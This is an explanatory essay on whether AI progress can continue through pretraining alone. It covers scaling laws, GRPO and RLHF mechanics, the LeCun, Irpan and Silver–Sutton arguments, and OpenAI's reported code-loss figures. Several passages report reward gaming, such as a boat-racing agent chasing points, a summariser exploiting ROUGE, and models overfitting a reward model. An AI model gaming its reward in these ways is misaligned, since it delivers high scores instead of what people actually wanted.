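# Can AI progress continue on unsupervised pretraining without advances in reinforcement learning?

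## What do pretraining and reinforcement learning each do to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict trillions of tokens of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, they have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Whether AI could keep improving through better pretraining alone, without advances in RL, depends partly on what each method does to the parameters.

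### Predicting the next token

Suppose the pretraining data contains the sentence "The kettle was boiling, so she made the tea." The network receives "The kettle was boiling, so she made the" and assigns probabilities to possible next words, perhaps 0.4 to "tea", 0.2 to "coffee" and very little to "bed". The correct next word is already in the text, so the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make "tea" more probable. It does the same at every other position in the sentence, then moves on to other documents. Because nobody has to label the text, researchers call this unsupervised or self-supervised learning, which mean the same thing here.

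A model needs a little grammar and some knowledge of kettles to predict the word "tea" in a sentence about a kettle. It needs much more to predict the last line of a proof, and a large enough body of text contains many proofs.

The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text of T tokens.

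$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92 on that token. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 1 would give zero. These losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and dividing by 0.693 (ln 2) converts them to bits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1 nat per token equals 1.44 bits, or a perplexity of 2.72, which means the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives its figures as "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss. Developers measure the loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

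A model's loss depends on how its developer cuts text into tokens and which text the developer tests it on, so losses from different laboratories cannot be compared directly. The loss also has a floor above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know where the floor lies for its own data. The loss also misses some gains in capability. For example, letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity.

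### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts the loss from the resources that went in. The textbook form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is compute (or data, or the number of parameters), $L_\infty$ is the floor, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the runs. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides, and the curve becomes a straight line:

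$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

This is why researchers plot these curves on logarithmic axes. The runs span a wide range, and a straight line is easy to check by eye and extend. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

The line is also easy to misread. Its axes are logarithmic, so each equal step down it requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, in a version of the law with no floor on the loss. At that rate, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, and a further 11% reduction takes a hundred times the original compute. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. These constants come from one old set of experiments and shouldn't be used to plan a data centre, but the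 pattern of diminishing returns matters more than the exact values.

"Equal" here means equal in percentage terms, since the vertical axis is logarithmic too. Many charts of AI progress instead plot benchmark scores on a linear vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) proposes calling these "log-x charts". A straight line on such a chart means that each additional *point* of score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the steady climb makes logarithmic returns look better than they are.

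Compute is a convenient summary of two separate choices, how many parameters (N) the model has and how many tokens (D) it trains on. A common form of the law keeps them apart:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The term in N shrinks as the model grows and the term in D shrinks as the data grows, but increasing one can't make up indefinitely for a shortage of the other. A small model eventually lacks the capacity to learn more from additional text. Even a very large model is limited by a small corpus, so a shortage of text could stall pretraining even when more compute is available.

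None of these formulas predicts what a model will be able to do at a given loss. OpenAI, which argues for loss as a measure as strongly as anyone, concedes that it was not clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### From a base model to one that answers

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The base model has the knowledge, but it surrounds the answer with text that resembles scraps of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms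 and stops.

The simplest way to turn a pretrained model into one that answers questions is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers and continue training the model with the same next-token loss. They usually compute the loss only on the answer tokens, so that the model does not also learn to imitate people asking questions. The dataset is far smaller than in pretraining (around a million examples is plenty, according to Lambert), and the adjustments to the model are smaller too. Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, because a person or another model has already written the answer that the model should give to each prompt.

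### One reinforcement-learning update, step by step

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers without giving it worked solutions to imitate. For example, if the task is to add up all the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100, the training set includes the result, 1683, but not the steps to reach it.

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model, including its reasoning and final answer. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated rollouts differ. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which documents the training of a well-known Chinese reasoning model, describes sampling 16 rollouts for each question. Suppose 4 of the 16 reach the correct answer, 1683, while others count 34 multiples instead of 33 and get 1785.

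A short program then compares each final answer with the stored one and awards 1 or 0. It ignores the reasoning. (DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.)

Next, the algorithm works out how much better or worse each rollout did than its siblings. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of this kind of training, the advantage of rollout *i* is

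$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and G the number of rollouts in the group. With 4 successes in 16 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Finally the parameters move. For any token that the model wrote, calculus gives the direction in parameter space that would make that token more likely in that place. The update goes along this direction in proportion to the advantage:

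$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the model's probabilities. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier, so if a rollout is rewarded for reaching 1683, a pointless digression is reinforced as much as the step that determined the answer. With one number for thousands of tokens, the model gets little information about which of them helped. GRPO also clips the update to limit how much a single batch can change the probabilities. It can add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, though many implementations now omit it.

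Each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* covers 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went through 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

Reinforcement learning updates a model in much the same way as pretraining, which also pushes up the log-probability of tokens. Pretraining does this with a constant weight of 1 on text that other people wrote, while reinforcement learning uses a weight that can be negative, on text that the model has just produced. If all 16 rollouts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, so the model learns nothing from the question. The model must therefore already get a problem right some of the time before this kind of training can help with it. At the start of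 reinforcement learning, that occasional success comes from pretraining and any fine-tuning that followed.

### Where the reward comes from

In the worked example, the reward came from an automatic check. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits tasks with a known answer or a test that a program can run, such as mathematics, code that can be checked with unit tests, and instructions like a word limit.

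Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no such check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, gets round this by training a second network to stand in for human judgement. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The score then replaces the 1 or 0. The rest of the loop (sample, score, adjust) is essentially the same, and *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, describes it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. However, a reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for too long learns to produce answers that score well but aren't what people want.

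Lambert says roughly that supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of question and answer, RLHF mostly shapes style and subtler preferences (with a smaller gain in capability), and RLVR raises performance where answers can be checked. A developer may well use all three on one model. DeepSeek used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Of the three, RLVR matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, the intermediate working, before they answer. Arguments over how far reinforcement learning has driven recent progress are usually about RLVR.

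### The order of the stages

Few developers publish the full training sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training a model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining proper used about 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Mid-training followed, with runs of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then another 100 billion tokens chosen to accustom the model to long documents. All these stages used next-token prediction, and together they produced what the institute calls the base model.

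The base model then went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training the base model took about 47 days and the later stages about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute at the largest laboratories, so their ratio can't be inferred from this one.

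Mid-training is the stage with the vaguest boundaries. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that it has no agreed definition and proposes defining it as a stage that uses amounts of compute and data between those of pretraining and those of the later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adds that the data are more specialised than in pretraining but still mixed with general text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, treat it as a bridge between pretraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into their mid-training mix to prepare the model for the later stages. A present-day base model may therefore have seen many worked chains of thought before any reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text may come from other models that were trained with reinforcement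 learning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) moves reinforcement learning itself into the middle stage.

The order of the later stages also varies. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on the best of its own outputs, and reinforcement learning again. Several recent recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, involve training separate specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then combining their skills through distillation, where a single model learns to imitate the specialists' outputs.

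### Spending compute on the answer

The methods described so far change the model's parameters. Inference scaling leaves them unchanged and uses more computation each time someone runs the model. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or it can make many attempts and keep the best one, if there is a way to identify it. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. Forethought compares the choice to giving an employee more time on each task instead of more years of training.

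Performance tends to rise with the logarithm of the computation used to answer a question. If ten times the computation raises a benchmark score by 10 points, a 30-point gain takes a thousand times the computation. The user pays for that computation on every question, whereas a developer pays for a training run once.

The effects of inference scaling and reinforcement learning are hard to separate in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although the rewards covered only correctness and format. A reasoning model that outscores its own base model has different parameters and usually also generates many more tokens per answer, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much each change contributed.

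## Where does the argument come from, and what exactly does it claim?

The argument that pretraining can sustain AI progress is older than today's language models. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave its best-known version at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Synced (2019) reported that he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" that year.

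### LeCun's cake

The proportions of the cake stand for amounts of information. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun estimated how much a machine has to predict on each trial under each kind of learning. In RL, it predicts a single occasional reward, which carries a few bits. In supervised learning, it predicts a human-supplied label, which carries between 10 and 10,000 bits. In unsupervised learning, it predicts any part of its input from the rest, which can amount to millions of bits.

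LeCun supported this with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so experience would have to supply about 10⁵ constraints per second to set the strength of every synapse. Labels and rewards come far too rarely for that, and Hinton concluded that only the senses provide enough.

The estimate measures how much a machine could learn from each source, but not how much of that would be useful. LeCun called the millions of bits "unreliable". His main example was predicting the next frames of a video, where much of the detail may not matter, though he also mentioned filling in missing stretches of text. He noted on one slide that the cake was "not a jab at RL". The abstract of his 2016 NIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, describes predictive models of the world as a necessary component of RL and planning.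 A system might get most of its information from prediction and still need a little reward to make use of it.

### Irpan on what went wrong with reinforcement learning

Alex Irpan, who worked on RL for robots at Google, made the practical case against RL in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). When people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought that answer was right at least 70% of the time.

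One of his complaints was that RL needed too much practice. Atari video games were a standard test at the time, and a system called Rainbow DQN took about 18 million frames (83 hours of play) to reach human performance on the median game. Most people pick up these games within a few minutes.

Rewards also encouraged unintended behaviour. In a boat-racing game, a program collected power-ups instead of finishing the race because power-ups earned more points. The software company Salesforce used RL to train a summariser on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The summariser had the highest ROUGE score but wrote broken fragments of sentences, so Salesforce chose a different model.

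Reinforcement learning could fail even with a sensible reward. One simulated robot, rewarded for running speed, learned to move on its back. When Irpan trained a program to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest tasks available, three of ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

Nearly all of these systems started from random parameters and knew nothing about their task. One future Irpan found plausible was using RL only to fine-tune a model that had already learned by some faster method, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo had done. Developers now train language models in this order. A pretrained model doesn't have to discover by random trial that robots run on their feet, so the 2018 figures for wasted practice are a poor guide to RL today. His complaint about faulty rewards still applies, though, because a better starting point doesn't fix them.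 Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied two years later that new methods had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list.

### The labelling bottleneck

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (August 2020), Irpan wrote that over the previous five years unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected, and deep RL only a little faster than he expected. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, prompted him to write the post, but he had already revised his forecasts before people began experimenting with it.

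He had previously expected labels to limit progress. A developer can define a model ten times larger without hiring ten times as many people, but ten times as many labels take ten times as much human work. He estimated that a model ten times larger needs 4 to 50 times as much data, so the labelling would eventually become unmanageable.

Irpan thought reward functions had much the same problem. A person defines success and the model works out how to achieve it, but in practice someone also has to check that the model isn't exploiting a flaw in the definition. The alternative is for human raters to supply the reward, which is also labelling. Pretraining avoids this, since nobody had to verify every sentence GPT-3 learned from.

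The automatic checks used in RLVR weaken the comparison. Once someone has supplied the answer to a mathematics problem, a developer can score any number of rollouts against it. Irpan's point applies more strongly to RLHF, and to tasks where people would first have to build a reliable test.

### Irpan's forecasts and his 2024 update

Irpan's forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. He also gave a rough split of progress between computing power and better ideas.

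| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Compute / ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 | 50 / 50 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 | 65 / 35 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 80 / 20 |

These are one researcher's judgements. In 2020 he said he had chosen the exact years by gut feeling, and he called the split a "horrid simplification". Better unsupervised learning was only one of his reasons for moving the dates. He also thought he had underestimated improvements in research tools and been overconfident in general.

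The last column compares compute with new algorithms of every kind, including those for pretraining. It doesn't separate pretraining from RL, which also uses compute, so the split could still be 80/20 even if developers spent most of their compute on RL.

In his January 2024 update, Irpan saw no advance in unsupervised learning algorithms large enough to affect his forecast, and wrote that progress "feels compute driven". He also admitted he had been wrong in 2020 to expect that it would be very hard to make a next-word predictor act on a user's intentions. Supervised fine-tuning had turned out to be enough. By his account, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion.

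He judged RL less favorably. People working on RLHF had told him that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data were good. He still believed that better algorithms existed, but found it hard to justify looking for them when the same compute could go into more pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. He thought LeCun's cake analogy had come "slightly true".

Irpan brought his 10% date forward but kept his 50% and 90% dates. He thought AGI might come soon if scaling kept working, but could take a long time if it stopped. He worried more about data than hardware, because developers were already trying to train on everything on the Internet. He expected the solution to be models that produce their own training data, in something like the self-play that game-playing programs use. A language model would write text, a reward model would score it, and the results would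 feed back into training. He acknowledged that his outlook relied heavily on this working. Because this loop uses a reward, even his most pretraining-friendly forecast includes RL.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Together, LeCun's and Irpan's claims support an argument like the following. This is a reconstruction, and neither of them is committed to every line.

1. Most of the growth in AI capability has come from pretraining larger models on more data with more compute.
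2. More pretraining will continue to lower the loss, and lower loss will continue to bring new abilities.
3. Developers can find or generate enough data to keep going.
4. RL depends on rewards that people must define or check. These rewards are expensive, carry little information and are open to exploitation.
5. Additional compute therefore buys more capability in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning than in RL.

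*Conclusion:* AI progress can continue through better pretraining even if RL doesn't advance.

The conclusion doesn't depend on RL being a poor method. Even if RL worked very well, pretraining might still produce progress without it, only more slowly. The premises about reward explain why a developer would choose pretraining, but not whether pretraining would be enough.

The step from lower loss to new abilities is more vulnerable. A better base model might contain abilities that people can use only after RL makes them reliable. The loss could then fall as predicted while users of a model without RL notice little improvement.

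The claim about additional compute also depends on when it was made. In January 2024, Irpan was comparing pretraining with RLHF, which developers used largely to shape how a model answers. A little more RLHF improved models less than a little more pretraining did, but that doesn't show how a large amount of another kind of RL would compare.

### What counts as progress, and what counts as no advance

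People who agree with the conclusion can mean different things by it. "Progress continues" might mean that the pretraining loss keeps falling, that models become more useful, or that AI eventually reaches human-level work in Irpan's sense. "Without advances in RL" might mean that developers use no RL at all, that they keep using today's methods, or that the methods improve while the compute used for RL stays fixed.

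| | Loss falls | Useful abilities grow | Human-level work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No RL at all** | Nearly trivial | Contested | Contested, and hardest to defend |
| **Today's methods frozen** | Nearly trivial | Some growth likely, amount contested | Contested |
| **Better methods, fixed RL compute** | Nearly trivial | Likely, but RL may deserve part of the credit | Contested |

The first column is nearly trivial because developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, normally before RL begins. If the scaling laws hold and there is enough data, the loss falls whether or not RL advances. RL could still matter indirectly, for example if models trained with it write some of the pretraining data, or if sales of those models pay for the next pretraining run.

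Whether useful abilities would keep improving without any RL depends on the starting point. A developer who gave up RL today would lose whatever RL had added and have to make up the difference with pretraining and fine-tuning. Models improving from that lower level might take some time to pass the best current ones.

Freezing the RL methods is closer to what most people would mean by a standstill. Developers would apply the same algorithms and the same kinds of reward to each new base model. It would be surprising if a better base model gained nothing from this, so the dispute is over how much. Crediting the gain to pretraining also requires holding the RL budget constant, because otherwise a developer could run an old algorithm for a hundred times as long and count the improvement as progress without advances in RL.

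If instead RL methods improve on a fixed compute budget, RL has advanced in the ordinary sense. That case helps show whether RL needs ever more compute, but it is a weak test of whether AI progress needs better RL.

Every row of the table lists human-level work as contested. Irpan defines AGI to include physical as well as office work, and he gives even odds of reaching it by 2045 by any route. In 2020 he called a route based mainly on scaling unlikely, and in 2024 he called it plausible, but he gave no separate odds for it. The claim that pretraining alone would reach AGI is much stronger than anything in his posts.

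### The case for learning from experience

Another school of thought holds that imitation cannot be the main source of progress for long. In an interview that Smith published in *The Future of ML*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, explained that supervised feedback shows a learner what it should have done, while a reward only evaluates what it did. LeCun treats this lack of instruction as a weakness in his estimate. Sutton's side also sees an advantage in it, because a learner that isn't shown the answer can find one that no instructor knew.

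In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) turn this into a claim about the future of AI. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that it "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They give two reasons. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies.

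They illustrate the ceiling with historical examples. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by testing hypotheses against the world, which a system that only imitates its era's reasoning does not do.

Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to generate their own data by acting. Their main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. Its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker, and AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton add that any *fixed* procedure for making synthetic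 data will soon fall behind the model it is meant to improve, while an agent's experience gets harder and richer as the agent gets stronger.

Silver and Sutton also reject the premise that rewards are scarce. They would reward an agent for the consequences of its actions rather than have an expert score its plan before anyone tries it, because the agent then can't discover a good plan that the expert underrates. People already measure many consequences, such as exam results, error rates, profits and resting heart rates. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and adjust the mixture when the user was dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

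This proposal only partly answers Irpan. A measurement such as step count can be gamed as easily as points in a boat race, and Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing and correcting the reward over time, with no guarantee of success. They also concede that physical experience takes time, since nobody can complete a drug trial overnight. Their best evidence comes from games and formal mathematics, where a program can check results quickly and exactly. They acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

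The ceiling they describe also applies to imitating people, which is narrower than prediction in general. A model that predicts video, as in LeCun's main example, or the readings of scientific instruments learns from the world without human judgement in between. But such a model only observes, and can't choose the experiment that would settle a question.

Although they are on opposite sides of the argument, Irpan in 2024 and Silver and Sutton in 2025 all expected human data to run short and models to produce the replacement. Irpan expected this to let developers keep scaling much as before, while Silver and Sutton expect it to make RL the centre of the field. Silver has since acted on that belief. According to *Learning from Experience* (2026), he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

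### What reasoning models changed

When Irpan updated his forecast in January 2024, most RL on language models was RLHF, which he described later that year as "barely RL". OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, that September. Observers widely believed, without confirmation, that OpenAI had made it by training GPT-4o further. If so, the improvement came without a new pretraining run. The improvement was also uneven, since people preferred o1 to GPT-4o for programming and mathematical calculation, but not for simple text editing.

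Irpan changed his emphasis within the year. In January he had described search, which uses extra computation to explore possible answers, as a fallback if better ideas ran out. In *Late o1 Thoughts* (December 2024), he said that any researcher who believed in scaling should be investigating computation at the time of use. He cited an older experiment on the board game Hex, in which a tenfold cut in training compute could be offset by about 15 times as much compute during play. Training uses vastly more compute than choosing a single move, so this trade is very favorable. Irpan warned that Hex is an ideal case, with a clear winner, and that he expected the trade-off to be several orders of magnitude worse on messier problems. The post gives no new dates for AGI.

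Reasoning models therefore make the claim about where additional compute helps most harder to defend. In early 2024, a developer chose mainly between more pretraining and more fine-tuning. A year later, the options included reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and longer chains of thought, which worked together. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in December 2025 that RLVR had become the new major stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

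A later form of the objection about human labour concerns the practice environments used in RL. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) questioned how people could expect human-level AI soon and also be enthusiastic about scaling up RL. He argued that if a human-like learner were close, training on checkable outcomes would have no future. Laboratories were instead building skills into models one at a time, and a supply chain of companies had formed to make practice environments for tasks such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People have to build those environments, much as they had to label the datasets that worried Irpan in 2020, although a developer can use each environment for many rollouts.

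## Is pretraining still getting better?

The case for pretraining depends on the loss continuing to fall. For more than three years after GPT-4, outsiders had little way to check whether it was falling at the largest laboratories. The benchmark scores that companies published for finished models mixed the effects of pretraining, RL and longer chains of thought. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. The losses have fallen a long way since GPT-4, but unevenly, with a steep drop in 2026.

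### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its base models' loss on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. Because the snapshot doesn't change, a lower loss can't come from an easier test. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies most on that loss when it judges its pretraining. He adds that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on.

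He gives approximate losses for two named models and one unnamed model, and a range in which he expects new abilities to appear. The other columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Base model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Bits needed to store 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1,430 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1,310 |
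| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1,100 |
| Range OpenAI expects to enter next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | 980–1,010 |

The "typical" probability is a geometric mean, equal to *e* raised to minus the loss. The last column shows why Pachocki calls pretraining "training a compressor". An ideal compression program that uses a model's predictions needs −log₂ *p* bits to store a token to which the model gave probability *p*, so tokens with higher predicted probabilities need fewer bits. With the 0.76 model, such a program could store the same code in about 16% less space than with GPT-4.

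A 16 percent change in this number separates GPT-4 from a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki thinks small changes in the number have gone along with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of a written chain of thought, which encouraged OpenAI to develop that ability into reasoning models. He reports that the models became strikingly capable in cybersecurity and mathematics once the number fell below 0.8.

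The post's chart has more points than its text, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss is similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The losses start to improve again with GPT-5.3, drop a long way by GPT-6.2, and are lower still for the unreleased model. Pachocki also notes a "steep acceleration in 2026" in the last part of the curve. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

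Raschka and Mowshowitz drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same chart. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says it confirms what he had argued for a year, that pretraining kept improving but was too boring to get much attention while everyone was watching RLVR. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Raschka is right about the curve as a whole, although Mowshowitz's conclusion holds for its middle section.

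The flat middle may mean that OpenAI trained much bigger base models and the loss did not fall, which would count against the pretraining argument. Or it may mean that OpenAI kept releasing products built on base models of roughly the same quality, which would have little bearing on that argument. GPT-4.5 is evidence for the second explanation, because it was a larger base model released during those years and its loss was lower.

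### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. It could happen in a few ways, which don't all distort the curve in the same direction.

The most concrete possible problem with the chart is a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o uses the newer o200k. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens long under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one. A model that uses the old tokenizer and has a loss of 0.91 nats per token has a total loss of 910 nats on the file. If a second model uses the new tokenizer and predicts the file equally well, its total loss is also 910 nats, but its loss per token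 is about 1.01, which makes it look worse than the first.

If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch to o200k, and if o200k splits code into fewer tokens, then models from GPT-4o onwards were better than the chart suggests, and part of the plateau comes from the change of tokenizer. The size of that part depends on how much o200k shortens code in particular. The later drop is harder to explain this way, because a switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o can't lower the loss of GPT-5.3.

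Dividing by the length of the file in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, removes the problem:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that labs may need to report this figure to compare models that use different tokenizers.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small, which makes each model's measured loss less certain. This affects comparisons between models less, because they are all tested on the same files, and an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss. Random error could easily obscure which of two neighbouring releases has the lower loss, but it is a less convincing explanation for a large fall in loss that continues over several releases.

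The more serious limitation seems to be that OpenAI's published figures cover only code. Raschka gives deciding how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the dull work that still produces gains. A developer who raises the share of code will probably get a model that predicts code better, but it may improve little or not at all on history or law. Some of the 2026 drop could come from such a shift, and figures for code alone can't show whether it did.

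The size of the fall is also hard to judge because the floor is unknown. If the floor for this code were zero, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have eliminated 16% of the avoidable loss. With a floor of 0.5 it would be 37%, and with a floor of 0.6 nearly half. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, with each small reduction in loss bringing a larger gain in intelligence. That may well be right, but a flattening curve would then be compatible with both stagnation and rapid progress, which makes the loss hard to use as evidence.

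A related doubt is whether a lower loss improves ability. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's mathematical results arrived with the 0.76 model, but points out that the lower loss may not have caused them, since everything else about the models was improving as well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind similarly caution that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model accurate. These doubts matter more for Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use the loss in setting limits on development than for the question here, because the loss directly measures what pretraining optimises, even if it is an imperfect guide to ability.

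### What the other laboratories have disclosed

Microsoft is the only other large developer with a figure on the same scale. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. Suleyman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said this was roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company, with its own training run, has therefore scored well below GPT-4's 0.91 on a test it didn't design.

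A month earlier, Suleyman had told staff that Microsoft's base model was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's and had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relays a Business Insider report of the 15 October meeting. The published score suggests instead that the two base models are roughly equal. The compute figure rests on Suleyman's word and on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, and he had an obvious reason to present it well to his employees. If it is even roughly right, better methods as well as bigger computers are lowering the loss.

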